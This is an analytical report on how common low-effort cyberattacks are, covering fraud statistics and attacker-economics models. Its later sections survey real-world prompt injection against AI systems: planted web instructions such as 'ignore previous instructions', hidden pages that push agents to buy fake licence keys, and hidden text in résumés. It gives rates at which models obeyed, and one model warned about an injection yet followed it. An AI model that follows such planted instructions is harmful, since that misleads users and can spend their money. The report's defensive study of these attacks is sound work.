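Companies rarely hire outside investigators over a phishing email that did no damage, so phishing appears less common in data on breaches and investigations than in estimates of all cyber crime. DSIT estimates that UK businesses experienced 5.19 million cyber crimes in a year, of which all but about 70,000, or roughly 99%, were phishing. Phishing was the first step in 16% of the breaches in Verizon's data. Kutscher reports that email phishing began only 6% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated, while phishing by phone began 11%.

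These figures could all be accurate. DSIT counts a phishing message as a crime if an employee engaged with it or if it was aimed at the organization by name, even when nothing was lost. Verizon counts only cases in which someone obtained data, and Mandiant sees only cases in which a client sought its help. The higher the threshold for being counted, the fewer simple attacks are included. Investigators' reports are therefore good evidence about what serious intrusions look like, but they overstate how much effort the average attack takes.

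### Losses that depend on a few answers

Loss estimates have a further problem, because a few victims lose most of the money. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2016) shows how a single answer can therefore distort a survey's estimate. If researchers question 1,000 people to represent a population of 200 million, each answer stands for 200,000 people, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion to the national estimate. Mistakes don't cancel out, because a respondent can exaggerate a loss without limit but can't report one below zero.

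In a 2006 FTC survey of 4,917 people about identity theft, the researchers discarded two answers as unreliable. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion and tripled the total.

Florêncio and Herley recommend comparing the mean loss with the median as a warning sign. They model losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the probability of a loss of size x is proportional to x^−α. The share W of all losses that falls on the top fraction P of victims is then

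W = P^((α−2)/(α−1)).

For American household wealth, α is about 2.32 and the mean is about four times the median, so the top 1% hold 33% of the total. An early set of FBI complaint figures had a mean loss of $5,580 and a median of $575, a ratio of 9.7. That ratio corresponds to an α of about 2.05, with the top 1% accounting for roughly 80% of losses.

Survey estimates of losses are even less reliable when the crime is rare. If a crime affects 2% of people, a survey of 1,000 will include about 20 victims. Even if losses are no more concentrated than wealth, one of those 20 will account for about half of the estimate.

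Complaint totals avoid part of this problem because nobody scales them up to a whole population, so a false complaint of $50,000 adds only $50,000. The finding that live conversation accounts for most of the losses reported to the FBI also doesn't depend on one or two people, since investment fraud alone drew almost 73,000 complaints. But correcting for under-reporting multiplies all reported losses, including false ones, by about 15 if the reporting rate is 6.7%.

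Large losses also seem to be overrepresented in complaints. Among fraud victims in England and Wales who lost money, ONS found that 70% lost less than £250 and only 1% lost £10,000 or more. The FTC's 13% is for a slightly lower threshold in another country, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that people with large losses are much more likely to complain. The frauds that take criminals the most effort tend to cause large losses, so they probably make up a larger share of complaints than of all successful frauds.

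### Correcting for detection

An example with invented numbers shows how much these effects could matter. Suppose 95% of the successful attacks in a dataset are low-effort and 5% are high-effort, and that a low-effort success has a 90% chance of entering the data, while a high-effort one has a 30% chance. Dividing each observed share by its chance of entering the data gives 95 / 0.9 = 105.6 and 5 / 0.3 = 16.7, so low-effort attacks make up about 86% of all successful attacks and high-effort attacks about 14%.

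Other detection rates give very different results from the same 95 to 5 split:

| Chance of detection, low-effort | Chance of detection, high-effort | True low-effort share | True high-effort share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 95% | 5% |
| 90% | 30% | 86% | 14% |
| 9% | 3% | 86% | 14% |
| 90% | 10% | 68% | 32% |
| 90% | 5% | 51% | 49% |
| 90% | 1% | 17% | 83% |
| 30% | 90% | 98% | 2% |

A dataset that misses 95% of all crime can still show the right mix of low-effort and high-effort attacks if it misses both at the same rate, so severe under-reporting doesn't by itself discredit the premise that most attacks are low-effort. High-effort attacks would be the majority only if low-effort ones were more than 19 times as likely to enter the data.

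"Detection" here means that someone both notices an attack and reports it. Espionage is hard to notice, which lowers the detection rate for high-effort attacks, but large frauds are more likely to be worth reporting, which raises it. If the FTC's rates of 2.0% and 6.7% applied to low-effort and high-effort fraud respectively, the true split would be about 98% low-effort and 2% high-effort.

Among the FBI complaints that can be assigned an effort level, 46–67% are low-effort. If low-effort frauds are three times as likely as other frauds to enter the data, their true share is 22–40%. With the FTC's two rates, it is 74–87%. Complaint data therefore can't show whether most successful fraud is low-effort, because the answer depends on how likely low-effort frauds are to enter the data compared with other frauds, and nobody has measured that.

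The premise is much more likely to hold for attempts. If one low-effort attempt in 1,000 succeeds, compared with one high-effort attempt in ten, the corrected split of 86 to 14 would mean that low-effort attacks make up 99.8% of attempts.

### Attacks missing from every dataset

If the most skilled attackers are never caught, no correction to the reported figures will account for them. This is a bigger problem for spying than for fraud. Skilled attackers have stayed hidden for more than a year in some intrusions, and Mandiant has seen them clear system logs and disguise changes to files. But a thief has to take the money at some point, and the victim will usually notice that it's gone, even if they never learn how the thief did it.

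Three kinds of evidence could count against the objection:

- **Later disclosures.** If many skilled attacks are hidden, investigators should keep finding old ones. The number of known intrusions from, say, 2020 would go on rising for years. If it levelled off while detection tools improved, a large hidden remainder would become less likely.
- **Seized criminal records.** These list victims whether or not they complained. An analyst could sort the attacks by effort and measure the reporting rate for each group, which is exactly what the correction needs. The published accounts of the Hive case give one rate for all victims, with no such breakdown.
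- **Intelligence reports.** Agencies that watch the attackers don't depend on victims to notice anything. But they choose what to watch and what to publish, and they are likely to choose the most capable groups.

Independent sources can also be combined to estimate the total number of attacks. If one source lists 100 attacks, another lists 50, and 10 appear on both, the second source has found a tenth of the attacks on the first list. If it finds attacks in general at the same rate, there are about 500 in total. This estimate leaves out any attacks that have no chance of appearing on either list, and the critic believes such attacks exist.

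So the critic needs to say what share of successful high-effort attacks enters the data. In the invented example, the claim that most successful attacks are high-effort implies that this share is below one in twenty. Records seized from skilled groups should then list about twenty victims who are missing from the data for every one who appears in it. A much lower ratio would count against the claim.

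The objection can't be tested if its supporters treat every discovered attack as proof that the attacker wasn't among the most skilled. It would also give no estimate of how many attacks the most skilled attackers carry out.

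## Why attackers economize on effort

Economic models of crime give a separate reason to expect low-effort attacks, which makes gaps in crime records matter less. In these models, a criminal who has to make a profit avoids any work that costs more than it brings in. The models also predict when criminals will work harder.

### Why a scammer might want fewer replies

In an advance-fee scam, the sender promises a share of a fortune, then asks for payments to release it. Many senders mention Nigeria, the country people most associate with such scams. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) reports that in one online catalogue of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34% named another West African country.

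Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, suggests that the implausible story in a scam email helps the scammer. Sending the email takes almost no effort, but each reply leads to a long correspondence, and many people who reply will back out before they pay. A story that puts off almost everyone saves the scammer from writing to people who would back out later.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plausible email brings in 10,000 replies, 1% of them from people who would eventually pay. Pursuing each reply costs $20, and each victim pays $1,500. The scammer spends $200,000, collects $150,000 and loses $50,000. An implausible email brings in 500 replies, 60 of them from people who would pay. Now the scammer spends $10,000, collects $90,000 and earns $80,000. The implausible email loses 40 of the 100 possible victims, but the scammer no longer has to pursue 9,460 people who would not have paid.

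Herley's general formula is

expected profit = N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C],

where N is the number of potential targets and d is the share who are viable, meaning that they would pay if pursued. G is the net gain from a viable target, and C is the cost of pursuing someone who never pays. The attacker pursues a share t of the viable targets and a share f of the others. In the example, G is $1,480, and the implausible email makes t 60% and f about 4.4%. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if d is greater than C / (G + C), which here is 1.3%, so the plausible email's 1% falls just short.

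The formula assumes a single attacker who knows these quantities and can judge who is likely to pay. Real attackers have to learn by trial and error, and they can run out of money first. Herley considers an attack that succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts and earns 1,000 times the cost of an attempt. There is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 attempts all fail. If each attempt costs $20, the attacker has then lost $20,000 and can't tell whether the plan is bad or they were just unlucky. This gives criminals a reason to stick to methods that already work.

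Profits also shrink quickly when viable targets are rare. In one of Herley's examples, the most profitable strategy reaches 82% of viable targets when one person in ten is viable, but only 34% when one in a hundred is. A tenfold drop in viable targets therefore cuts the number of victims by a factor of 24.

Herley has no accounts from scammers or data on their replies, so the explanation for the Nigerian story remains a conjecture. Scammers may just be copying old templates. The suggestion that the story selects the most gullible people is also disputed. A flyingpenguin blog post with the same title as the paper, *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, quotes an account of research by Ottenheimer, who said that the victims were mainly well-educated westerners such as professors, doctors and bankers. That is a good reason not to picture the victims as ignorant, but it doesn't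 affect the arithmetic, which only requires that people who answer the odd email are more likely to pay.

The implausible email earns more than the plausible one only when a reply costs more than about $6.30 to pursue. If software cut that cost from $20 to $2, the plausible email would earn $130,000 and the implausible one $89,000. The FBI already sees investment scammers using AI to pursue replies, so scam emails may become harder to recognize even if the scammers are no more skilled.

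### Attacking everyone or choosing a few

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares two kinds of attack by how their costs grow. The cost of a scalable attack rises much more slowly than the number of targets. Once the infrastructure is in place, sending ten million phishing emails costs hardly more than sending five million, according to *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, Threatpost's report on Herley's talk. A per-target attack requires some work on each person, so doubling the number of targets doubles the cost.

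Revenue is N × Y × V for both kinds, where N is the number of people attacked, Y is the share who fall for it and V is the average amount taken from each victim. If a per-target attacker (p) and a scalable attacker (s) have the same budget, the per-target attacker earns at least as much only if

(Y_p / Y_s) × (V_p / V_s) ≥ N_s / N_p.

For the same money, an attacker can reach far more people with spam than by working on each target individually. Herley takes a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800, and assumes that it broke even. An attacker who spent an hour on each target, at the minimum wage, could reach 386 people for that amount, so the spammer reaches about 900,000 times as many.

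Personalization can't easily make up for that. In an experiment that Herley cites, generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and personalized ones fooled 72%, or 4.5 times as many. At that ratio, the per-target attacker's victims would have to be worth about 200,000 times as much as the spammer's.

But this comparison underestimates the per-target attacker, because real spam's success rate is far below 16%. The spam campaign made roughly 28 sales, worth about $100 each. An attacker with 386 targets could match that by taking $100 from 7% of them. Herley accepts that such low success rates give the per-target attacker an opportunity, but expects it to shrink. Mass attackers lower the price of stolen passwords and hijacked computers by flooding the market with them, while an hour of research on each target costs as much as before.

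A per-target attacker therefore needs victims with more to lose, and some way to recognize them in advance. BEC meets both conditions well, because a firm's accountant can make large payments and is easy to identify. This helps explain why the average BEC loss is much larger than the average phishing loss.

The same reasoning limits how much an attacker can profitably spend on tailoring. If tailoring made the spam campaign 4.5 times as successful, it would be worthwhile only if it added less than about three thousandths of a cent to the cost of each email. For a fraud that takes $1,500 from one recipient in 10,000, the same improvement would justify spending up to 52 cents per email. As automated tailoring gets cheaper, it should therefore spread to the most lucrative frauds first.

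Criminals can also combine the two kinds of attack. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) describes the advance-fee scam as a mass mailing followed by labour-intensive manipulation. The mailing takes little effort and lets criminals find the few people who are worth hours of conversation. This helps explain how live-conversation frauds (level 3 of the effort scale) can cause most reported losses even though criminals try to save effort.

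### Why many possible attacks never happen

Most people ignore most security advice, yet estimates put the share whose accounts are hijacked each year below 5%. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, try to explain the gap. Attackers can't find the weakest point in everyone's defences, though security engineers often assume they will. Herley later pointed out that even if there were two million attackers for the world's two billion internet users, each would have a thousand people to study.

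Florêncio and Herley instead assume that attackers are strangers who want only money, attack many people at once and compete with each other. The expected profit from using one method on N people is

profit = (1 − b) × Σ pᵢGᵢ − C(N),

where b is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud, pᵢ is the chance that person i falls for the attack, Gᵢ is the gain if they do, and C(N) is the cost of attacking all N people. The gains from easy victims have to pay for all the failed attempts. If there are too few easy victims, and no cheap way to pick them out, the attack loses money and even the most careless people escape it.

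Florêncio and Herley suppose that 1% of people use their dog's name as a bank password, and that software can find the dog's name for 1% and the bank username for 1%. An attacker would then get into one account for every million people attacked. If that account holds $100 and 100 attackers try the same trick, each can expect $1.

Multiplying the three percentages assumes that the traits are unrelated. But people who post about their dogs may be more likely to use a dog's name as a password, in which case the attack would find more victims. The conclusion also depends on the cost of researching a million people, which better software could lower considerably.

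A thief who gets into a bank account still has to get the money out. Banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves recruit money mules, people who receive stolen money and send it on by an irreversible method. Herley notes that a mule can be used only once or twice before transfers start to bounce. A thief with thousands of bank passwords may therefore be unable to use most of them, in which case stealing more would be wasted effort.

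Attackers may also pass over a technically impressive attack because an easier one is available. Researchers found a way to make a shop's card terminal accept a stolen European bank card without the correct PIN. Florêncio and Herley argue that criminals had little reason to use it, because European shops also accepted American cards, which didn't need a PIN.

### The least effort that works

Together, these models imply that a profit-seeking attacker uses the least effort that works. If two methods bring in the same amount, the one that takes less effort is more profitable. The attacker will do extra work only if the expected increase in gain outweighs it. The least effort that works can still be a lot, since a scammer may court someone for months if it takes that long to get their savings.

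The amount of effort that works best depends on the defence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each success brings in $1,000. Sending a fixed text costs 10 cents per target, and sending a tailored one costs $2. Refining a text by repeated trials costs $20,000 once, and each copy then costs 10 cents to send. Against a weak defence, all three methods succeed 1% of the time. Against a strong defence, the fixed text succeeds 0.005% of the time, the tailored text 0.5% and the refined text 0.8%.

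| Attack | Profit per target, weak defence | Profit per target, strong defence |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text | $9.90 | −$0.05 |
| Tailored text | $8.00 | $3.00 |
| Refined text, 1,000 targets | −$10.10 | −$12.10 |
| Refined text, 100,000 targets | $9.70 | $7.70 |

Against the weak defence, even a highly skilled attacker does best with the fixed text. Once the defence improves, an attacker with 1,000 targets should switch to tailoring, and one with 100,000 should pay for refinement. How much effort attackers make therefore depends on current defences as well as their abilities, so simple attacks alone don't show that criminals can't do anything more advanced.

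Attackers pay to refine an attack only once, so the cost per target falls as the number of targets grows. An attack that works on many identical copies of an agent would spread the cost of refinement in the same way. Several criminals can also spread it by using the same text. Someone who gets the refined text for free can send it for 10 cents per target, and will make a profit even with a short list of targets.

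A stronger defence can also send attackers elsewhere. If another group still has the weak defence, an attacker can earn $9.90 per target there by sending the fixed text, more than any option earns against the strong defence. The protected group then sees fewer attacks, but total crime may not fall much. Mandiant found that more intrusions began with phone phishing than with email phishing. Attackers may have switched because email filters don't screen calls, but one year's figures aren't enough to establish that.

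Defenders may economize too. Böhme and Moore's *The Iterated Weakest Link* models a defender who faces several threats and can pay to block each one. When the defender is unsure which attack is cheapest for the attacker, it can be rational to leave some threats unblocked until an attack occurs. Attackers then don't need to try harder methods until the defender blocks the easier ones. We would therefore expect a long run of simple attacks, and we could learn little from them about what attackers would do if defences improved.

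### Testing the models against attack records

The best test of the least-effort principle uses attacks on software. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, consider an attacker who already has a working exploit and must decide when to pay for a new one. They assume that the attacker is risk-neutral, meaning that only the average profit matters, and that keeping an old exploit running costs almost nothing. The best time to switch is

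T = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × Δθ × N],

where C is the cost of the new exploit, r is the revenue per infected machine, and Δθ × N is the number of additional machines that the new exploit could reach. λ is the rate at which people patch their machines, and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. An expensive exploit makes the attacker wait longer, while one that opens up many new machines is worth adopting sooner.

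To test this, Allodi and colleagues used records from more than a million computers whose owners shared data with the security company Symantec. They checked whether the second of two attacks on similar machines used the same flaw as the first. Reusing the same flaw was the most common pattern in every category of software they studied. A later attack became more likely to use a new flaw than the old one only after about 800 days.

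They also expected attackers to develop a new exploit for a different version of a program more often than a second exploit for the same version, because the second exploit would reach no additional machines. The results supported this for plug-ins but were mixed for server software.

The data are from 2013 or earlier, and Symantec could record only attacks that its software recognized, so the data probably overrepresent old exploits. Allodi and colleagues also couldn't observe when attackers adopted an exploit, so they used the time between attacks as a stand-in. And attackers who couldn't develop new exploits would reuse old ones too, regardless of whether new ones would be worth the effort.

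*The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the study, found that the arrival of new exploits depended on how often the software was updated, rather than on time or on knowledge of the flaw. This pattern makes more sense if attackers, or their suppliers, wait until an old exploit stops working well before introducing a new one. If attackers reused old exploits only because they had no alternative, there would be no obvious reason for new ones to follow updates.

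Not all attackers wait. In more recent figures, VulnCheck traced many of the flaws that ransomware groups exploit back to zero-day attacks. This is consistent with the least-effort principle, because a large ransom can pay for an expensive exploit, but it shows that attackers motivated by profit don't always use simple attacks.

The models' assumption that attackers calculate carefully is harder to defend. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) questions whether attackers have complete information and make rational decisions, and recommends that models include attackers' learning and fear of failure. Allodi (2018), who infiltrated a leading Russian cybercrime market to study its prices and services, wrote that the factors behind attackers' economic decisions remained unclear and unquantified. Without measurements of these factors, anyone who applies the models' formulas has to guess many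 of the inputs.

There is also some evidence that attackers aren't risk-neutral. *Detecting Ambiguity Aversion in Cyberattack Behavior to Inform Cognitive Defense Strategies* (2025) used statistical models to look for loss aversion (a stronger response to losses than to equal gains) and ambiguity aversion (a dislike of unknown odds) in attackers' behaviour. The estimated probability of ambiguity aversion was above one half in 15% of observations, but the estimate for loss aversion was never that high. These are model estimates, so they're weak evidence about what any attacker was thinking.

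Ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown odds, would give attackers another reason to reuse familiar methods. The reason matters to defenders because ambiguity-averse attackers may keep using a method after a more profitable one appears, while attackers who chose it only for profit should switch.

### Attackers who don't want money

All of these models describe attackers who seek profit. Florêncio and Herley explicitly exclude attackers motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame, and those who pursue one person for reasons other than money. They also exclude advanced persistent threats, which are skilled groups, often working for governments, that spend a long time inside chosen targets.

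Attackers who want to cause damage don't have to turn access into cash, which is one of the main obstacles to ordinary crime. Herley gives the example of the journalist Mat Honan, whose attackers spent several hours getting into his Twitter and iTunes accounts and then wiped several of his devices. A profit-seeking criminal might not have bothered, because that access would probably have been hard to turn into money.

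Choosing a particular target also changes which methods are worthwhile. *Oft Target* considers an adversary who wants to identify the members of a private chat group that communicates through the anonymity network Tor. This adversary does far better by concentrating on the group than by collecting whatever traffic is available, and the paper argues that concentrating on the group is also more realistic. Most Tor users would not interest this adversary, so averages across all users would be a poor measure of the danger to the group.

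These attackers still have limited staff, money and time. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* points out that spies need to finish before a secret loses its value. They still have some preference for easy methods, because a spy agency that can get a document with a simple phishing email has no reason to try anything harder. A thief should stop when the expected cost exceeds the expected takings, but an agency may keep going until it has what it wants or runs out of time or money. If the simple email fails, the agency's next attempt may take far more effort than would be profitable for any fraud.

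## Attacks on AI systems observed in the wild

If attackers use the least effort that works, most attacks on AI systems should be simple as long as simple ones succeed. Researchers and security companies have searched web pages, job applications and traffic to decoy servers for real attacks. Most of what they found is crude, but the largest searches looked for wording already known from crude attacks, so they may have missed more sophisticated ones.

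### Attacks on earlier machine-learning systems

Many academic methods for fooling machine-learning models use gradients, calculations that show how a small change to each part of an input would affect the model's output. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, for cases in which criminals used gradients, and found none.

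Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose phishing-website detector uses deep learning. In July 2022 alone, the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, which human experts had to check. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small subset of the others, they found simple tricks that attackers had known for decades.

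This sample would not include the most successful attacks, because the detector would have confidently passed those pages as safe and the experts would never have seen them. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

An attacker can put a lot of effort into an attack without computing gradients. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, the first- and third-place teams in the 2021 phishing contest relied only on their knowledge of phishing. But both tried versions on the target and revised them, which is level 4 on the effort scale. The case studies are therefore good evidence that attackers can do without academic methods, but weaker evidence that they don't refine their attacks.

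Some systems give attackers little feedback, which makes it difficult to refine an attack. When Apruzzese and colleagues described Facebook's spam filter, it had four layers, the first of which were meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The final verdict drew on several layers and was not immediate, so a spammer could not easily tell which change had helped.

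*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who build or run AI systems about what outsiders could access. Only 4.1% of the systems gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, which gradient attacks usually assume. About 37% of respondents said outsiders could make no queries, 16% said they could make fewer than 100, and another 16% said there was no limit. Only 4.8% said outsiders could make between 100 and 1,000 queries, the range that eight of the eleven published attacks in the paper's comparison needed.

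Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers are often too generous to the attacker. But an attack that needs a few hundred queries would have been possible against 24–29% of the surveyed systems, counting those with higher query limits or none. The survey also predates most agents. They recruited respondents in mid-2023 and left out people who said they worked only with products such as ChatGPT. An attacker can often practise on a commercial agent by subscribing to it.

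The papers that describe attackers as sparing with effort overlap in the people involved as well as in their citations. The idea for Apruzzese's paper came from a 2022 seminar that opened with a talk by Kathrin Grosse. Grosse later led the survey and is one of the two lead authors of *Beyond Predictable Paths*, by Pustozerova and colleagues.

### Instructions planted on the public web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) report the largest count of attacks aimed at language models. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts. They built a list of 3,963 search phrases by collecting known attack phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", and swapping in synonyms. They also searched Censys and Shodan, which scan machines connected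 to the internet.

The search produced 31,206 matches, but tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases. Two reviewers sorted the matches, partly in groups, and kept those that worked as instructions to an AI system rather than as quotations or examples. They kept 15,387 injections, about half of the matches, on 11,722 pages. In Common Crawl alone, injections appeared on about 8 pages per million.

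Most of the injections are copies or near-copies. Khodayari and colleagues grouped them into 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95% of the injections. The most common template, with 3,504 instances, is a command to ignore all previous instructions and return random numbers.

The number of injections is a poor guide to the number of people who write them. One template, a request for a story, appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. Another, an instruction to repeat a fixed text indefinitely, appears on 1,018 hosts, half of all those in the study. On 1,017 hosts, injections appear in a header named X-LLM (a header is technical information that a server sends with a page and that browsers don't display). The similar counts suggest that many operators copied one text into their server settings.

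Khodayari and colleagues also classified what the injections were for:

| Aim | Injections | Hosts | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system | 8,894 | 1,864 | Return random numbers |
| Protect content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 | Do not train on this content |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 | If you are an AI, include a given word in your response |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 | Drop the current task and do another |
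| Improve someone's reputation | 1,521 | 139 | Give only positive reviews |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the system prompt |

The figures add up to more than 15,387 because an injection can have several aims. Between 27% and 47% of the injections are defensive, meaning they protect content or detect AI visitors. For example, a website might use one to catch automated applicants filling in its forms.

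The true share of defensive injections may be higher. Khodayari and colleagues class disruption as offensive, but 78% of all injections are in content that the site's operator published. A site owner who tells AI visitors to return random numbers may be trying to spoil the data of companies that copy the site without permission. Khodayari and colleagues see these injections mainly as part of the conflict between content owners and automated data collection. A user whose agent reads such a page may get a useless summary, but the site owner has not committed fraud or theft.

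Few of the injections resemble ordinary cybercrime. Thirteen were attempts to steal data, of which nine targeted the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and four targeted other secrets. Another 157 contained destructive commands, such as one to delete a database table. Together, the two groups make up about 1% of the total. Some of the reputation injections may also promote scams, but Khodayari and colleagues don't count those separately.

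Nearly all the injections are machine-directed, and about 87% are hidden from human visitors. They are also static. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then. Copying a fixed text into a page and leaving it there for a year is level 1 effort.

### How often models obey

Khodayari and colleagues tested whether the injections work on a random sample of 100 distinct ones. They asked 13 models to summarize the pages that contained them, giving each model every page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. They then checked by hand whether the model had followed the injection instead of summarizing the page.

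Models followed 3.9% of the injections when they received the page as plain text, and small models followed 8%. Formats that preserved the page's structure lowered the rate across all models to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Plain text lacks the markup that shows a sentence was hidden, so an injected command looks like any other sentence.

The structured formats appear safer partly because some models failed to produce a summary, which is different from resisting the attack. Pages with all their code were too long for some models to take in. They produced errors in 20% of trials with the page's code and 26% with the server's full response.

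Across all formats and models, the injection succeeded in 81 of the 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The rate for closed commercial models was 0.6%. These models also pointed out the injection in a quarter of their trials. In six trials, a model warned about the injection but followed it anyway.

The web injections' success rate of 1.6% is far higher than that of the spam campaign Herley analysed, which made about 28 sales from 350 million emails. But this comparison overstates how well the injections work, because most of the successful ones would produce nonsense rather than money. The experiment also involved no tools, and a model that only writes a summary can't send a payment. Khodayari and colleagues caution that complete agents could be more or less vulnerable.

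### A second scan, and signs of growth

In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Brunner, Liu and Pande of Google describe a similar search, which had three filtering steps. They first searched Common Crawl for well-known signatures, such as "if you are an AI". They then used Google's Gemini model to classify each suspicious passage by its purpose and by whether it belonged to the surrounding text. Finally, people reviewed the results.

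Most of the injections they found were pranks, attempts to rank higher in AI search results, helpful guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to keep AI agents away. One site had an injection meant to lure agents to a page that loads an endless stream of text. Some of the search-ranking prompts were more elaborate, and at least one seemed to come from an automated marketing tool.

Google also found a few attempts to steal data and several sites with commands to delete the files on a user's machine. Most looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners. Researchers published more advanced methods of data theft in 2025, but Google found no significant use of them. Some attackers may not have needed them yet, and others may have used them where the scan didn't look.

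Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the underlying counts, so the rise could represent a few dozen new cases or several thousand. Both criminals' attempts and site owners' experiments would raise the figure.

Both scans found mostly crude injections, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because both searched Common Crawl for known phrases and are likely to miss the same attacks.

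### Pages that try to make agents pay

Security companies have found a few pages with a clearer criminal purpose. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), by Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, describes a page that the group reported in December 2025. The page advertised military glasses with a fake discount and fake customer comments. It also contained hidden text addressed to any AI system that might review the advertisement, claiming that a compliance team had already checked it and repeating the word "APPROVED".

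This was the first real-world attempt Unit 42 knew of to get past an AI advertisement checker, but it knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked on a deployed checker. Unit 42 also found pages that tried to start unauthorized payments or send users to fraudulent payment links. It counted 22 techniques for hiding or wording the injections. An attacker can copy several known techniques onto one page, so this variety does not necessarily show much effort.

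The best-documented payment scam is a website that the security company Zscaler found and described in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. The site posed as the documentation for a piece of programming software, and its creators filled it with keywords to make it rank high in search results. An agent seeking help there with an error would read, in hidden text and in data meant for search engines, that the solution was to buy a $3 licence key. The site offered payment by card or cryptocurrency, and displayed a fake key after a cryptocurrency payment.

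The site showed human visitors the same payment options, so the scam needed no separate version for machines apart from the hidden text, and its story would be plausible to both. Zscaler linked the site to ten code repositories, each of which led to a similar site. Building them took some work, but the text did not need to change for each victim. The attack is therefore still level 1 unless the attackers first tested it on agents, and Zscaler has no evidence about whether they did.

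To test whether the scam could work, Zscaler ran an agent in a sandbox with 26 models, giving it tools for browsing and paying and no spending limit. Four of the models (15%) paid. This rate is much higher than those Khodayari and colleagues found, perhaps because buying a missing licence, unlike returning random numbers, fits the task. But the agents, tasks and models also differed, and Zscaler doesn't report how many times it tested each model.

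A second site impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the site told AI systems to ignore earlier instructions and treat it as the official site. None of the 26 models treated the fake as official when the test included the real site. When the real site was left out, one model did so with other web sources present, and a different model did so when the fake was the only source.

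Zscaler doesn't show that anyone lost money because an agent visited these sites. The scammers' cryptocurrency address had received payments, but for larger amounts than the site asked for, so Zscaler suggests they may have come from earlier scams. However, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, states in its AI-generated summary that the campaigns resulted in financial losses. Mascellino (2026) covered the same findings in a news article. All three reports rest on Zscaler's investigation, so they are not independent evidence.

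The absence of a report would be just as easy to explain. Few fraud victims complain even about losses of several hundred dollars, so they would hardly ever report a $3 charge for what looks like a software licence to the authorities.

### Hidden text in résumés

Many employers use language models to screen résumés, which they receive directly from people who have something to gain. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied two sets of résumés, 196,682 in total, from hireEZ, a recruitment software company. One set covered 17 months and the other six and a half years.

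They searched for hidden text rather than particular phrases. Their first detector looked for type smaller than about four points, text nearly the same color as its background, and similar signs. A language model then judged whether the hidden passage was an accident or an attempt at manipulation. The second detector compared an image of the page with the text software extracted from it, and reported any text that a person could not see.

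About 1% of the résumés contained a hidden injection. More than 90% of those injections contained no instructions, only information that might help the applicant, such as a list of skills or invented experience. Zhang and colleagues call this data injection. It falls outside the definition of prompt injection as planted instructions, but it can influence the same decision.

A search for commands would have found fewer than one in ten of the résumés with hidden text, which suggests how much a phrase search can miss. The web scan found only 48 injections that promoted job candidates, whereas 1% of the hireEZ résumés is nearly 2,000. Even counting only those with instructions, injections could be up to about 120 times as common per résumé as they are per page in Common Crawl.

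Some of these applicants may not have been trying to fool a language model. A hidden list of skills could also fool older screening software, which matched keywords. The share of résumés with injections spiked in 2024, when language models were already in wide use, and then fell slightly, while the number of such résumés kept growing with the volume of applications. This timing is consistent with applicants trying to influence language models but doesn't prove that they were.

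The study would also miss an applicant who lied in visible text. *ResumeShield* (2026), which discusses the hireEZ data, notes that invented qualifications can work more reliably than injected instructions, because many systems sort a résumé into fields such as education and skills before scoring it. A false degree fits one of these fields, while an injected command may not. The lowest-effort attack that works in this setting may therefore be a plain lie, which is also highly naturalistic.

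### Decoy model servers

Other attackers look for computers that run language models without requiring a password. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026), in *OllamaDrama*, set up four decoys that imitated Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. In 84 days from June to September 2026, the decoys recorded 290,887 interactions from 2,793 internet addresses.

About 79% of the interactions were only requests for information, such as which models were available. More than half of the requests that included a prompt contained simple arithmetic, probably to check whether the server worked. Some of this traffic may have come from legitimate researchers who scan the internet.

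The actual attacks included both conventional hacking attempts and attempts to manipulate the model. Some visitors tried to install software that mines cryptocurrency or to read password files. Others told the model to ignore its instructions, including one who did so in French to get a link to a prank video. In 27 requests, someone tried to make the model ask its users for a Bitcoin donation. One series of attacks named several known software flaws by catalogue number, but some of the numbers didn't exist or belonged to unrelated flaws.

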